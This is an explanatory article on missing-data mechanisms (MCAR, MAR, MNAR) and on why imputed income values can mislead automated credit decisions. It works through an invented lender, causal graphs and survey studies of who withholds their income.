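# Missing at random and missing not at random in personal data, and why filled-in values mislead automated decisions

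## Missing values, imputation and automated decisions

Missing data are values that a record should contain but doesn't. Almost every large collection of information about people has some, and questions about money produce many of them. *Missing-data imputation*, a textbook chapter by Gelman and Hill (2006), describes a 2001 telephone survey of New York City families in which all 1,501 respondents stated their level of education but 16% refused to state their earnings.

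Statisticians often handle missing values by imputation, which means replacing each one with an estimate and then analysing the data as if it were complete. The technique developed in survey work, where the aim is usually to estimate a figure for a whole population. Organisations can also use it in automated decisions about individuals. If a loan applicant doesn't give an income, for example, the lender's program can estimate one and continue. The estimate then helps determine whether that person gets the loan, a use that survey statisticians did not design imputation for.

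### Records, blanks and the missingness indicator

A record is what an organisation has stored about one person. Statisticians lay records out as a table, with a row for each person and a column for each variable, such as age or income. Gelman and Hill print five records from the New York survey. The table below shows them with some columns removed and two new columns, headed M, added.

| Age | Earnings (thousands of dollars) | M for earnings | Attitude to the police (coded 0 or 1) | M for attitude |
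|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | blank | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 37 | 135 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 40 | blank | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 42 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 24 | 0 | 0 | blank | 1 |

M is the missingness indicator. It equals 1 when a value is missing and 0 when it is observed, and every cell of the table has its own M. The 24-year-old earned nothing and told the interviewer so, which makes that zero an observed value like any other. The 31-year-old may have earned nothing or may have earned a fortune. A program that stores blanks as zeros destroys the difference between these two people, and M preserves it. (Many textbooks use the mirror image. In *Concepts in incomplete data*, a chapter of Stef van Buuren's book on imputation, the indicator is R, equal to 1 when the value is observed, so that M = 1 − R.)

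Most of the theory assumes that a true value exists for each blank and that the analyst knows where the blanks are, but neither is guaranteed. Van Buuren gives the example of a questionnaire that lists diseases with a box to tick beside each one. An empty box may mean that the person does not have the disease or that they skipped the question. Nothing in the data shows which, so M itself is unknown.

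The blanks in the table are examples of item nonresponse, where a person takes part but leaves a particular question unanswered. In unit nonresponse, the person refuses or fails to take part at all. Survey organisations usually compensate for unit nonresponse by giving extra weight to the people they did reach, and reserve imputation for skipped questions. A lender faces item nonresponse when someone applies and wants an answer but has left the income box empty.

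### Why a personal value is missing

Hospitals need to know why a value is missing, because a test that was never run calls for a different next step than a patient who would not answer. *DataAbsentReason* (2019), a list from HL7, which sets standards for exchanging health records, therefore has separate codes for a person who declined to answer, a person who did not know, a question nobody asked, a value hidden for privacy or security, a system error, and a value that could not exist. Most of these reasons also apply to income and other personal information, and the law adds another reason.

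Refusing to answer is the clearest way of choosing to leave a value missing. A person who knows their income but refuses to give it is a withholder, and the rest of this section is mainly about withholders. Someone with irregular work, by contrast, may not know their annual income, and would leave the box empty even if they were willing to answer. Surveys often treat these two cases alike. *Imputation of Unreported Data Items* is a Census Bureau guide to the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey of US households. It counts both "Don't know" and "Refused" as item nonresponse, and the Bureau's staff fill both gaps by the same methods.

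Some values are missing because the organisation never asked for them. The designers of a form may leave a question out, route some people past it, or give different people different versions of a questionnaire to keep each one short. Van Buuren classes these gaps as intentional and skipped questions as unintentional. The terms refer to the data collector's intention, so a person's deliberate refusal to answer counts as unintentional missing data.

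In other cases the law restricts what an organisation may ask. *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, part of the US equal credit opportunity regulations published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, bars creditors from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, apart from listed exceptions such as the monitoring of home loans. It also bars questions about birth control or plans to have children. Before asking whether any income comes from alimony, child support or separate maintenance, a creditor must tell applicants that they need not reveal such income if they do not want it considered. An applicant who uses that right may report an income lower than the true total. M then equals 0 because the income field is filled in, even though part of the income is missing.

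The remaining two reasons for a missing value involve no one's choice. A value can be lost through a fault in transmission or a clerk's coding error, or it can be inapplicable, as in HL7's example of the date of a man's last menstrual period. Van Buuren points out that it makes little sense to impute something undefined. Undefined values need to be distinguished from values that are unstated but easy to work out. In the New York survey, ten of the people who refused to give their earnings had already said they worked zero months in the previous year, so Gelman and Hill could set their earnings to zero by logic alone.

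An empty box with no code beside it could stand for any of these reasons. The reason matters because it affects the missingness mechanism, the usually unknown rule that gives the probability that a value is missing given the data. People may withhold their income because it is embarrassingly low or conspicuously high, so the probability that it is missing can depend on the income itself, whereas a server failure loses values regardless of what they are. Statisticians classify mechanisms by what this probability depends on, and how far a filled-in value can be trusted depends on the class.

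### Ways of filling the gap

Mean imputation is the simplest method. The analyst averages the reported incomes and writes that average into every blank, so everyone who skipped the question has the same income on file. *Ad-hoc solutions*, another chapter of van Buuren's book, allows it at most as a quick fix when only a few values are missing.

A finer version uses the average of the person's group, so a younger applicant's blank receives the mean of the younger applicants who answered. In regression imputation, the analyst uses the people who answered to fit an equation that predicts income from variables known for everybody, then fills each blank with the equation's prediction. Gelman and Hill did this for 241 missing earnings in the New York survey, with predictors that included sex, education, immigration status, months and hours worked, and receipt of welfare.

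In hot-deck imputation, the analyst finds a respondent (the donor) who resembles the nonrespondent (the recipient) on the variables known for both, and fills in the recipient's missing income with the donor's reported income. Andridge and Little (2010) explain in *A Review of Hot Deck Imputation for Survey Non-response* that the name comes from the punched cards on which agencies once stored their data; the deck was "hot" because the machine was still processing it.

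For decades, the Current Population Survey has filled in missing incomes with hot decks, which copy answers mechanically. The Census Bureau keeps a grid of cells for each question. Suppose the cells for one question depend on race (Black or non-Black), sex, and age (up to 25, or over 25). When the program reaches the record of a 64-year-old white man who answered, it stores his answer in the cell for non-Black men over 25, replacing the previous value. If he had not answered, the program would have given him the value already in that cell, which came from the last man in that group who answered. For weekly earnings, the Bureau matches on age, race, sex, usual hours, occupation and education, which makes several thousand cells. Fine grids run short of donors, and Andridge and Little cite one version of the earnings procedure with 11,520 cells, some of which held nonrespondents but no one to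 copy from. The usual remedy is to merge cells until there is a donor.

Random-draw imputation deliberately adds chance to the filled-in values. In its crudest form, the analyst replaces a missing income with one picked at random from the incomes people reported. A better form starts with the regression prediction and adds a random error about as large as the regression's errors for people whose income is known. The added error restores the spread of real incomes, which predictions alone understate.

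In multiple imputation, the analyst repeats the draw to make several completed copies of the data, which are identical wherever people answered but can differ in the filled-in values. The analyst then runs the same analysis on each copy and pools the results, counting the differences between copies as extra uncertainty. *Multiple imputation in a nutshell*, also by van Buuren, gives two examples of how these differences reflect uncertainty about the missing value. If a survey respondent can walk but skipped the question about whether they can get up from a chair, nearly every copy will have "yes". If a woman's height is missing and nothing else is known about her, the copies will differ a good deal.

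All of these methods, as analysts ordinarily apply them, use the answers people gave to estimate the missing ones. *Sex-dependent predictors of binge drinking among males and females in North Dakota*, a health study in which 16% of respondents did not report their income, used hot deck imputation to fill the gap and listed the assumptions this required. Within each cell, whether someone answered had to be a matter of chance, and the donors had to be representative of the nonrespondents given such variables as education, age, race and drinking habits. Analysts can build in a different assumption, for example by raising every imputed income by some amount, but they must then justify the amount using knowledge from outside the data.

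From here on, "naive imputation" means filling in a single value on the assumption that nonrespondents resemble respondents, then using that value as if the person had supplied it. Mean, regression, hot-deck and random-draw imputation are all naive when decision-makers use them this way. Multiple imputation represents the uncertainty about the missing value, although its ordinary form makes the same assumption about nonrespondents.

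### From an estimate to a decision

Andridge and Little state that survey statisticians impute to get sound estimates of means, correlations and similar quantities, rather than the best possible prediction of each missing value. If half the filled-in incomes are too high and half are too low, the survey's average may still be right.

An automated decision reverses the priorities. Here a computer program applies a fixed rule or a statistical model to one person's record and produces an outcome for that person. Many such programs end in a threshold rule: if a number reaches a set level, the result is yes, and if it falls short, the result is no. For a lender that looks only at income, with x for the applicant's income and t for the cut-off, the rule is

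approve if x ≥ t; decline if x < t.

Real lenders usually combine many variables into a score, but a cut-off on the score works in the same way. The rule uses only whether x is above or below the cut-off t. If the cut-off is $52,000, a person who earns $80,000 but whose income is filled in as $55,000 gets the right decision despite a $25,000 error, while a person who earns $51,000 but whose income is filled in as $53,000 gets the wrong decision from a $2,000 error. The rule also doesn't take into account how certain the number is, so a guess of $53,000 passes just as a payslip for $53,000 would.

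Before opening an account, a US card issuer must consider whether the applicant can make the minimum payments, based on their income or assets and their current debts, under the CFPB's *§ 1026.51 Ability to Pay*. The rule treats reviewing no information about income or assets as unreasonable, so an issuer with no other information cannot ignore a blank income field. It may get the information from the applicant, from its own dealings with the applicant, or from third parties. The official commentary also allows it to use a statistically sound model that "reasonably estimates a consumer's income or assets".

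### An invented lender

Checking each decision against the truth requires knowing everyone's true income, which real data with blanks cannot provide. The rest of the argument therefore uses one invented population, described below.

A lender has 1,000 applicants. Half are younger and half are older, and each earns either $30,000 or $80,000 a year.

| Age group | Earn $30,000 | Earn $80,000 | Total | Mean income |
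|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 300 | 200 | 500 | $50,000 |
| Older | 200 | 300 | 500 | $60,000 |
| All | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | $55,000 |

The mean income is (300 × $30,000 + 200 × $80,000) ÷ 500 = $50,000 for the younger group and (200 × $30,000 + 300 × $80,000) ÷ 500 = $60,000 for the older group. Real populations have far more than two income levels, but using two keeps the arithmetic short enough to do by hand.

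The lender approves anyone with an income of $52,000 or more and declines everyone else. If it knew every income, it would approve the 500 people who earn $80,000 (200 younger and 300 older) and decline the 500 who earn $30,000. It always knows an applicant's age. The rule doesn't use age, but the lender may use it to estimate an income.

Now 250 of the 1,000 leave the income question blank. Each is an original individual with a true income of $30,000 or $80,000, and each will have a completed record containing whatever figure the lender's program fills in. The lender has 1,000 ages and 750 incomes, but not the table above, and the averages it computes from the 750 may not match the means in the last column. The 250 could come from any of the four combinations of age and income, in any mix that the size of each allows, and the lender can see only how many are younger and how many are older.

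## The three classes of missing data

The missingness mechanism affects how many of the lender's 250 blanks belong to people who earn $30,000. Statisticians sort these mechanisms into three classes, called missing completely at random (MCAR), missing at random (MAR) and, where neither of those applies, missing not at random (MNAR).

The classes go back to the statistician Donald Rubin. Before the mid-1970s, analysts commonly assumed that values went missing entirely by chance, according to Mohan and Pearl's *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018). Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976) worked out when an analyst can safely ignore the process that causes values to go missing. For many purposes, an assumption weaker than pure chance turned out to be enough.

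### Definitions

Let obs be the values a record contains, mis the true values of its blank fields, and M the indicators that mark which fields are blank. The missingness mechanism is P(M | obs, mis), the probability that a person with those values leaves exactly those fields blank.

Data are MCAR if this probability is the same for everyone, whatever their values:

P(M | obs, mis) = P(M).

Data are MAR if the probability may vary with the observed values but, among people whose observed values are the same, does not vary with the missing ones:

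P(M | obs, mis) = P(M | obs).

Data are missing not at random (MNAR) if the probability that values are missing depends on the missing values themselves (mis), even among people whose observed values (obs) are the same. P(M | obs, mis) then doesn't simplify to P(M | obs).

MCAR is a special case of MAR, because if the probability that a value is missing depends on none of the data, it does not depend on the missing values. The name MCAR came later than the idea. *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) notes that Rubin's original paper paired "missing at random" with a separate condition, "observed at random", and that the two together amount to MCAR.

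### Three versions of the 250 blanks

In the lender's data, obs is an applicant's age group and mis is their income, so a mechanism is a rule that gives P(M = 1 | age, income). The table applies one rule from each class to the same 1,000 applicants. Its counts of blanks are expected values, so a 10% chance of withholding among 300 people gives 30 blanks.

| | MCAR | MAR | MNAR |
|---|---|---|---|
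| Chance of withholding | 25% for everyone | 10% if younger, 40% if older | 40% if earning $30,000, 10% if earning $80,000 |
| Blanks: younger, $30,000 (300 people) | 75 | 30 | 120 |
| Blanks: younger, $80,000 (200 people) | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Blanks: older, $30,000 (200 people) | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Blanks: older, $80,000 (300 people) | 75 | 120 | 30 |
| Mean income of the 750 respondents | $55,000 | $54,000 | $60,000 |
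| Mean income of the 250 withholders | $55,000 | $58,000 | $40,000 |
| Mean income of younger respondents | $50,000 | $50,000 | $55,000 |
| Mean income of older respondents | $60,000 | $60,000 | $64,600 |

In the MCAR version, the 750 respondents are representative of the full 1,000. Half earn $30,000 and half earn $80,000, as in the whole population, so every average the lender computes is right. Having less data only makes the lender's estimates less precise.

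In the MAR version, older applicants withhold their income four times as often as younger ones, but within each age group high and low earners withhold at the same rate. Of the respondents, 390 earn $30,000 and 360 earn $80,000, for a mean of $54,000 against a true $55,000. The respondents' mean is too low because older people, who earn more on average, make up half the applicants but only 300 of the 750 respondents. The mean for each age group is still correct. Since the lender knows everyone's age, it can correct the overall mean by weighting each group by its share of applicants: (500 × $50,000 + 500 × $60,000) ÷ 1,000 = $55,000.

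The same repair fails in the MNAR version. Here 300 respondents earn $30,000 and 450 earn $80,000, so their mean is $60,000, while the withholders (200 low earners and 50 high earners) average $40,000. Respondents are also unrepresentative within age groups. Among younger respondents, 180 earn each income, although 60% of younger applicants earn $30,000. Reweighting the two age groups moves the estimate only from $60,000 to about $59,800, because nearly all of the error is within the groups, and the lender has no other variable to correct it with.

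### When the mechanism can be ignored

Statisticians call a missing-data mechanism ignorable if modelling it would not change their conclusions. The proof that a mechanism is ignorable uses the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data as a function of the unknown quantities the analyst wants to estimate. Values of those quantities that make the observed data more probable have more support.

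The analyst needs two models. One, f(obs, mis; θ), gives the probability of the values themselves and depends on parameters θ, such as the share of high earners in each age group. The other, g(M | obs, mis; φ), is the missingness mechanism and depends on parameters φ, such as the rates of withholding. The analyst sees obs and M but not mis, and therefore has to add up the probabilities over every value that the missing data could have had:

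L(θ, φ) = ∫ f(obs, mis; θ) × g(M | obs, mis; φ) d(mis).

Under MAR, g does not vary with mis. It is a constant as far as the integral is concerned, so it can move outside:

L(θ, φ) = g(M | obs; φ) × ∫ f(obs, mis; θ) d(mis) = g(M | obs; φ) × f(obs; θ).

All the information about θ is now in f(obs; θ), which does not depend on the missingness mechanism. Multiplying it by g scales it by the same factor at every θ, so g does not affect which θ fits best or how much better one θ fits than another. The analyst can therefore drop g without estimating φ.

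This last step also requires θ and φ to be distinct, meaning that every possible θ can occur with every possible φ, so learning one rules out no value of the other. Bayesian analysts, who start with a probability distribution over the parameters, need θ and φ to be independent in that distribution. Suppose the lender were certain that high and low earners in each age group are equally likely to withhold, and that the proportion of the group that withholds is always half its proportion of high earners. The blanks would be MAR, but counting them would reveal something about incomes, and an analyst who dropped g would lose that information. Such links are unusual, and van Buuren's chapter *Concepts in incomplete data* treats MAR as the more important of the two conditions.

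The younger applicants show the algebra at work. Let θ be the share of them who earn $80,000 and φ the chance that a younger applicant withholds. Someone who answers "$80,000" contributes θ(1 − φ) to the likelihood, and someone who answers "$30,000" contributes (1 − θ)(1 − φ). A withholder could have either income and contributes θφ + (1 − θ)φ, which equals φ. The unknown share θ has cancelled out. In the MAR version, 180 younger applicants answer "$80,000", 270 answer "$30,000" and 50 withhold, so the likelihood is

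θ¹⁸⁰(1 − θ)²⁷⁰ × φ⁵⁰(1 − φ)⁴⁵⁰.

The part of the likelihood containing θ is largest at θ = 180 ÷ 450 = 0.4, the true share. The MNAR version has two withholding rates, φ₃₀ for low earners and φ₈₀ for high earners, so each withholder contributes θφ₈₀ + (1 − θ)φ₃₀. Because the rates differ, θ does not cancel out of this term. An analyst who ignores the mechanism will count 180 answers of each kind and estimate the share of high earners as 0.5.

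The result also shows what imputation relies on. By Bayes' rule,

P(income | age, M = 1) = P(income | age) × P(M = 1 | age, income) ÷ P(M = 1 | age).

Under MAR the last two terms are equal and cancel, so withholders of a given age have the same distribution of incomes as respondents of that age. *Imputing Income in the CPS* (Rubin, 1983) explains that the Census Bureau's hot deck relies on this assumption. If the Bureau added 10% to each donor's income before copying it, the model would be nonignorable. In the lender's MNAR version, the terms do not cancel, so low earners are 60% of younger applicants but about 86% (0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 0.28) of younger withholders.

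The term "ignorable" is easy to misread. Under MAR, the analyst may ignore the mechanism but not the variables that drive it, and van Buuren warns that a valid estimate has to take those variables into account. The plain average of $54,000 in the MAR version is wrong because it leaves out age.

MAR and distinct parameters are together sufficient for ignoring the missingness mechanism, though Seaman and colleagues note that they are not always necessary. *Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) derives conditions weaker than MAR for predicting an outcome rather than estimating parameters.

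### The data in hand and all possible data

In the formula for MAR, the right-hand side, P(M | obs), already contains some of the information it is supposed to predict, because which values count as observed depends on M. *Missing at random* (Farewell, Daniel and Seaman, 2021) calls the most common formulation intuitive on the surface but misleading in its detail. A more careful version compares two complete datasets that differ only in the values that end up missing. MAR requires the missingness mechanism to give that pattern of missing values the same probability in both.

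Seaman and colleagues distinguish two versions of this condition, which differ in the patterns it has to cover. Data are "realised MAR" if the condition holds for the blanks and observed values that actually occurred, which was Rubin's original definition. They are "everywhere MAR" if it holds for every pattern of blanks and every set of values that could have occurred. *Clarifying missing at random and related definitions* (Mealli and Rubin, 2015) makes the same distinction and calls the second, stronger condition "missing always at random".

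Suppose five new applicants to the lender, two earning $30,000 and three earning $80,000, follow the MNAR rule. The chance that all five answer is 0.6² × 0.9³, or about 26%. If they do, the pattern cannot depend on missing values because there are none, so the data are realised MAR. They are not everywhere MAR, because under the same rule a low earner could easily have withheld an answer. Seaman and colleagues describe letters in which two statisticians, Heitjan and Diggle, disagreed about such a case. Heitjan called a dataset with nothing missing MAR, and Diggle replied that it was not, because the chance of observing the variable depended on its value. Heitjan was right about realised MAR, and Diggle was right about everywhere MAR.

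The definitions support different claims. Realised MAR is enough to weigh the evidence in one dataset by its likelihood. Claims about how a method performs over repeated use, such as that its estimates are right on average or that its 95% intervals contain the truth 95% of the time, generally require everywhere MAR. A lender that runs the same program on every month's applicants relies on claims about repeated use, so from here on "MAR" means everywhere MAR.

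Under either definition, "the data are MAR" is shorthand for a claim about a mechanism rather than the data themselves. *What is meant by 'P(R|Yobs)'?* (2018) shows formally that, for the same observed data, one candidate mechanism can be MAR and another not. Authors also differ over which mechanism they mean. Seaman and colleagues read Rubin's definition as a condition on the model the analyst assumes, while some later writers seem to have meant the true process. An analyst can therefore assume MAR, correctly ignore the mechanism under that assumption, and still get a wrong answer because the assumption does not match how applicants behave.

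### Misreadings and hard cases

*Missing data in ecology* (Dumelle, Trangucci and colleagues, 2025) describes MAR as often misunderstood, perhaps partly because of the word "random". In everyday speech the word suggests something haphazard, which is closer to MCAR, but MAR allows very regular patterns. If the lender's form skipped the income question for all older applicants and every younger applicant answered it, the data would be MAR even though chance played no part. The probability of a blank would be 1 for every older applicant and 0 for every younger one, whatever they earned. The data would still be useless for estimating older people's incomes, because methods that rely on MAR need at least some answers from each kind of person.

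Deliberate refusals can fall into more than one class, and so can accidents. Mohan and Pearl imagine a school study in which some students' weights are missing. If students lose their questionnaires by accident, the data are MCAR. If teenagers of certain ages refuse to answer out of rebellion, the data are MAR, because the school has everyone's age on file. If obese students refuse out of embarrassment, the data are MNAR. An accident can also produce MNAR data, as when a faulty web form deletes every income of $100,000 or more because it has more than five digits.

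A missing-data class is always relative to a set of variables, as Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random*. The same blanks can be MNAR in one organisation's files and MAR in another's, depending on what else each organisation recorded. Suppose half of the lender's applicants do casual work and half are salaried. Casual workers make up 80% of the low earners and 20% of the high earners in each age group. Half of the casual workers decline to state their income, whatever they earn, and every salaried applicant answers.

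| | Earn $30,000 | Earn $80,000 | Withhold | Mean of respondents | Mean of withholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 400 | 100 | 250 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Salaried | 100 | 400 | 0 | $70,000 | none |

This produces the same blanks as the MNAR version: 200 low earners and 50 high earners, with the same split by age. The data are MNAR for a lender that knows only age, and its estimate stays near $60,000. If the lender also asks for occupation, the data are MAR. It can then see that the withholders are all casual workers and give them the $40,000 average of the casual workers who answered, which produces the correct overall mean of $55,000. Van Buuren gives a similar example from a study of children's growth. Heavier children may refuse to be weighed but let someone measure their waists, and recording those measurements makes it more realistic to assume that the missing weights are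 MAR.

**Distrust.** This example replaces casual work with distrust of lenders. Half the applicants are distrustful, including 80% of low earners and 20% of high earners in each age group, and half of the distrustful withhold their income. The numbers are the same again. Nobody withholds because of their income, and distrustful high and low earners are equally likely to withhold. Income still predicts who withholds, because distrust is more common among low earners. The data are therefore MNAR unless the lender has recorded distrust or something that captures its link with income, and an application form is unlikely to record either. If distrust varied with age but had no relation to income within an age group, the data would be MAR. The class depends on whether withholding is still related to income once the recorded variables are held fixed.

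Some blanks have no value behind them, as when an unemployed applicant leaves "years with current employer" empty. The definitions of MCAR, MAR and MNAR all depend on whether the chance of a blank changes with the missing value, so none of them applies here. Dumelle and colleagues treat data with no formal basis for measurement as fundamentally different from all three classes. Van Buuren discusses a clinical trial that measures quality of life, in which the score is missing for a living patient who skipped it but undefined for one who has died. The proposed remedy is to analyse the two groups separately. A lender can similarly separate applicants by first establishing whether they have a job.

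### The classes as causal graphs

Conditions on probabilities are hard to judge by intuition, so Mohan and Pearl translate them into causal graphs, in which each variable is a point and an arrow runs from a cause to its effect. M is also a variable, with its own causes. In the lender's case, every version of the graph has an arrow from age to income, and the class of missing data depends on how M is connected to income.

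| What affects withholding | Connection between income and M | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the graph | None | MCAR |
| Age | Income ← Age → M | MAR |
| Income itself | Income → M | MNAR |
| Occupation, which the lender records | Income ← Occupation → M | MAR |
| Distrust, which the lender does not record | Income ← Distrust → M | MNAR |

To read such a graph, the analyst traces every path between income and M, whichever way the arrows point. Accounting for a recorded variable in the middle of a path, such as age or occupation here, blocks that path. If recorded variables block every path, the data are MAR.

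With several incomplete variables, this test is stricter than Rubin's definition. Suppose a form asks for income and then savings, and ends early for anyone who leaves income blank. Whether people skip income depends only on their age, but among those who state an income, the chance of refusing to give savings may depend on that income. The graph then has an arrow from income, which is sometimes missing, to the missingness of savings, so the data fail the graph test. They are still MAR, because income affects the chance of a second blank only when the lender has that income on file. When income is missing, savings is always missing too. *Missingness-MDPs* (2026) calls the stricter condition, in which missingness may depend only on variables that are never missing, "simple MAR". Mathur and colleagues show that, under some technical assumptions, MAR data can fail the graph test only if the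 arrow that causes the failure has no effect whenever the variable it starts from is missing. An analyst who assumes MAR in such a case should be able to explain why the arrow would have no effect then.

Graphs also show that recording another variable and adjusting for it can add bias. When two arrows meet at a variable, as in A → C ← B, the path between A and B is blocked unless the analyst adjusts for C. Adjusting for C opens the path because two unrelated causes become related among people with the same outcome. For example, low hourly pay and short hours can each make an income small, so among people with small incomes, those with high hourly pay probably work short hours.

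Mathur and colleagues found a likely case in the Stockholm Public Health Cohort, where they studied whether people who did not identify as heterosexual were more likely to report a change in sexual identity later. Many participants dropped out, so their later identity was missing. Income was available from official registers for more than 99% of them, and common advice would have been to use it in the imputation. In the researchers' proposed graph, stigma affects both later identity and income, while parental leave affects both income and whether people respond:

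Later identity ← Stigma → Income ← Parental leave → M.

Leaving income out keeps this path blocked. The researchers expected that including it would bias the results, and when they included it, the estimated difference between the two groups consistently shrank. This fits the graph but doesn't prove it right, and they acknowledge that reality is probably more complicated. But the argument against using income requires only that it share one unrecorded cause with later identity and another with dropping out.

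They advise using fully observed variables that affect either the incomplete values or whether those values are missing, and leaving out the rest by default. Occupation qualifies in the lender's case because it affects both income and whether people withhold it. However, if no available set of variables achieves MAR, including a variable that affects only the missingness can increase the error, so they recommend repeating the analysis without such variables and comparing the results.

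All of this depends on drawing the right arrows, which requires knowing why people leave blanks. *Assumptions and analysis planning in studies with missing data in multiple variables* recommends including an arrow whenever its existence is in doubt, because this is more cautious. For an income question, the doubtful arrow runs from income to M, and a lender that includes it has to treat blank answers as MNAR.

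## Who withholds income, and why

Whether to draw the arrow from income to M depends on why people leave the question blank. Someone who hides a small income because it is small creates a different mechanism from someone who is put off by adding up four sources of pay. For a few surveys, researchers have tested the arrow directly by looking up nonrespondents' earnings in government records.

### Motives and the classes they produce

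*The Good, The Bad and The Ugly* (Bollinger, Hokayem and Ziliak, 2025) gives three reasons why people leave questions about earnings unanswered: ignorance, stigma and threat. Ignorance means not knowing the figure. Stigma is embarrassment about earnings that seem too low or too high compared with some norm. Threat covers tax evaders' fear of exposure and other people's fear that sensitive information will get out.

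Jabkowski and Piekut (2023), in *Not Random and Not Ignorable*, use a simpler division for European data, in which respondents find the income question either too sensitive or too hard. The question is harder than it looks because, to give a household's total income after tax, a respondent has to recall every member's pay, benefits and investment income, subtract the tax and add up the rest during the interview.

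The table separates these reasons into six motives and gives the class of missing data that each tends to produce.

| Motive | What the chance of a blank depends on | Likely class |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | A general reluctance to discuss money | MAR if this reluctance is unrelated to income among people with the same recorded values; otherwise MNAR |
| Distrust | Trust in the organisation, or in people generally | MNAR, unless trust is on file or unrelated to income |
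| Embarrassment | The income itself | MNAR |
| Fear of consequences | The income itself, or where it comes from | MNAR |
| Effort | Number of income sources, size of household | MAR if the form records these; otherwise usually MNAR |
| Not knowing | Who fills in the form, how regular the work is | MAR if the form records these; otherwise usually MNAR |

None of the six leads naturally to MCAR, which would require private, distrustful and busy people each to be spread evenly across every age, occupation and income.

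The European Social Survey asks people how much they trust others, which a typical loan form does not. Jabkowski and Piekut found that respondents with little trust refused the income question more often. They advise anyone imputing income in the survey to use trust as a predictor, along with household size, household structure and how much the person values conformity and security.

People withhold their income for different reasons, and one reason that depends on income is usually enough to make the data MNAR. Suppose 10% of the lender's younger applicants withhold their income for privacy, whatever they earn, and a further 10% of the younger low earners withhold it out of embarrassment. Privacy then accounts for 50 blanks (30 from low earners and 20 from high earners) and embarrassment for 30. Although most of the blanks are unrelated to income, low earners withhold it at twice the rate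 of high earners (20% against 10%), and the lender cannot tell which blanks are due to embarrassment and which to privacy.

### Looking up the missing earnings

In the United States, most of the evidence comes from the annual income supplement to the Current Population Survey, the source of the country's official income and poverty statistics. *Trouble in the Tails* (Bollinger, Hirsch and colleagues, 2019) traces the debate to a 1986 paper by the economists Lillard, Smith and Welch, who suggested that people with very low or very high earnings were the least likely to answer. They sorted white men into eight earnings bands and found a U-shaped pattern, with the most nonresponse in the top three bands. But their evidence for the conjecture was thin, because they could not observe what nonrespondents earned and had to place men in bands using a mixture of reported and predicted earnings.

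Matching the survey to official records avoids this problem. Greenlees, Reece and Zieschang did this in 1982 by comparing answers to the 1973 survey with income tax records for 1972. They found that the chance of answering fell slightly as earnings rose. Their sample included only male heads of household who worked full time all year in private, nonagricultural jobs and whose wives did not work.

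Bollinger and his co-authors repeated the exercise on a much larger scale. They took 508,288 wage and salary workers aged 18 to 65 from the 2006 to 2011 surveys and matched about 440,000 of them to Social Security earnings records, which come largely from employers' tax filings. The table shows nonresponse rates at different levels of recorded earnings.

| Position in the earnings distribution | Men not answering | Women not answering |
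|---|---|---|
| Bottom tenth | 26.7% | 21.3% |
| Third tenth | 21.7% | 20.2% |
| Fifth tenth | 18.9% | 19.4% |
| Eighth tenth | 17.6% | 17.4% |
| 91st to 95th percentile | 20.0% | 17.6% |
| 99th percentile | 27.1% | 18.9% |
| Top 1% | 32.0% | 24.3% |

Income nonresponse is high among people with the lowest incomes, lowest among those who earn comfortably more than the median, and high again among the very highest earners. This U-shaped pattern is more pronounced for men than for women.

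These raw rates rule out MCAR, but MAR could still hold if recorded characteristics, such as education, explained the higher nonresponse in the tails. To test this, Bollinger and colleagues controlled for potential work experience, race, marital status, citizenship, education, size of city, occupation, industry and year. Among men, the gap in nonresponse between the bottom tenth and the eighth tenth of earners shrank only from 9.1 percentage points to 7.6, and the gap between the top 1% and the eighth tenth shrank from 14.4 to 12.8. Among women, the corresponding gaps shrank from 3.9 to 3.1 and from 6.9 to 5.7. The researchers rejected MAR because earnings still predicted nonresponse among people who were alike on all these variables.

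A single straight line nearly hides this pattern because the opposite trends in the two tails largely cancel out. When the researchers fitted one using the logarithm of earnings, a 10% rise in a man's earnings went with a fall of little more than a tenth of a percentage point in his chance of not answering. Average earnings also obscure the pattern. According to the records, nonrespondents earned an average of $50,796 and respondents $47,895, in 2010 dollars. The two groups differed more in the spread of their earnings. After the researchers accounted for education, occupation and the other characteristics, the remaining variance in earnings was 37% greater among men who did not answer than among men who did, and 12% greater among women.

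The researchers also predicted each worker's earnings from characteristics such as education and occupation. When they sorted people by predicted instead of actual earnings, most of the U-shaped pattern in nonresponse disappeared. Nonresponse was much more closely related to actually earning very little or a great deal than to having the profile of a low or high earner. Many nonrespondents therefore have unusual earnings for people with their characteristics, which is a problem for any method that fills in their income from those characteristics. Among low earners, nonresponse was mainly associated with low hourly pay, and people who earned little because they worked few hours were less likely to leave the question unanswered.

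The survey interviews one person per household, who also answers for everyone else, so 48% of the earnings reports came from someone other than the earner. Nonresponse was 24.2% for these proxy reports and 16.4% when people answered for themselves, presumably because proxies often don't know what a spouse or lodger earns. However, the U-shape appears in both groups, so ignorance of other people's pay cannot fully explain it.

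The records are also incomplete. They leave out unreported cash earnings, so someone recorded as a low earner may have earned more. The researchers also found no record for 14% of the sample. Of those people, 38.0% had not answered the earnings questions, compared with 20.1% of people with a record, and 28.8% were foreign citizens, compared with 6.1%. To compensate, the researchers gave extra weight to matched people who resemble the unmatched ones, which itself relies on a form of MAR. Bollinger and colleagues think the remaining bias is minimal, because only 0.5% of people opted out of the matching and most other failures came from missing identifying details. A more recent Census Bureau working paper, *Non-Random Assignment of Individual Identifiers and Selection into Linked Data* (2026), warns that failed matches can bias such research. Even so, the unmatched people would have to be very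 unusual to erase gaps as large as those among men.

### Refusing and not knowing

The American figures combine people who refused with people who did not know. Jabkowski and Piekut separated the two groups using the European Social Survey, which interviews people in many countries every two years. Their data covered 199,507 respondents in 18 countries from 2008 to 2018. Interviewers showed each person a card with ten income brackets, based on the tenths of that country's income distribution, and asked which bracket contained the household's total income after tax. "Refuse" and "don't know" were not on the card, but the interviewer could record either.

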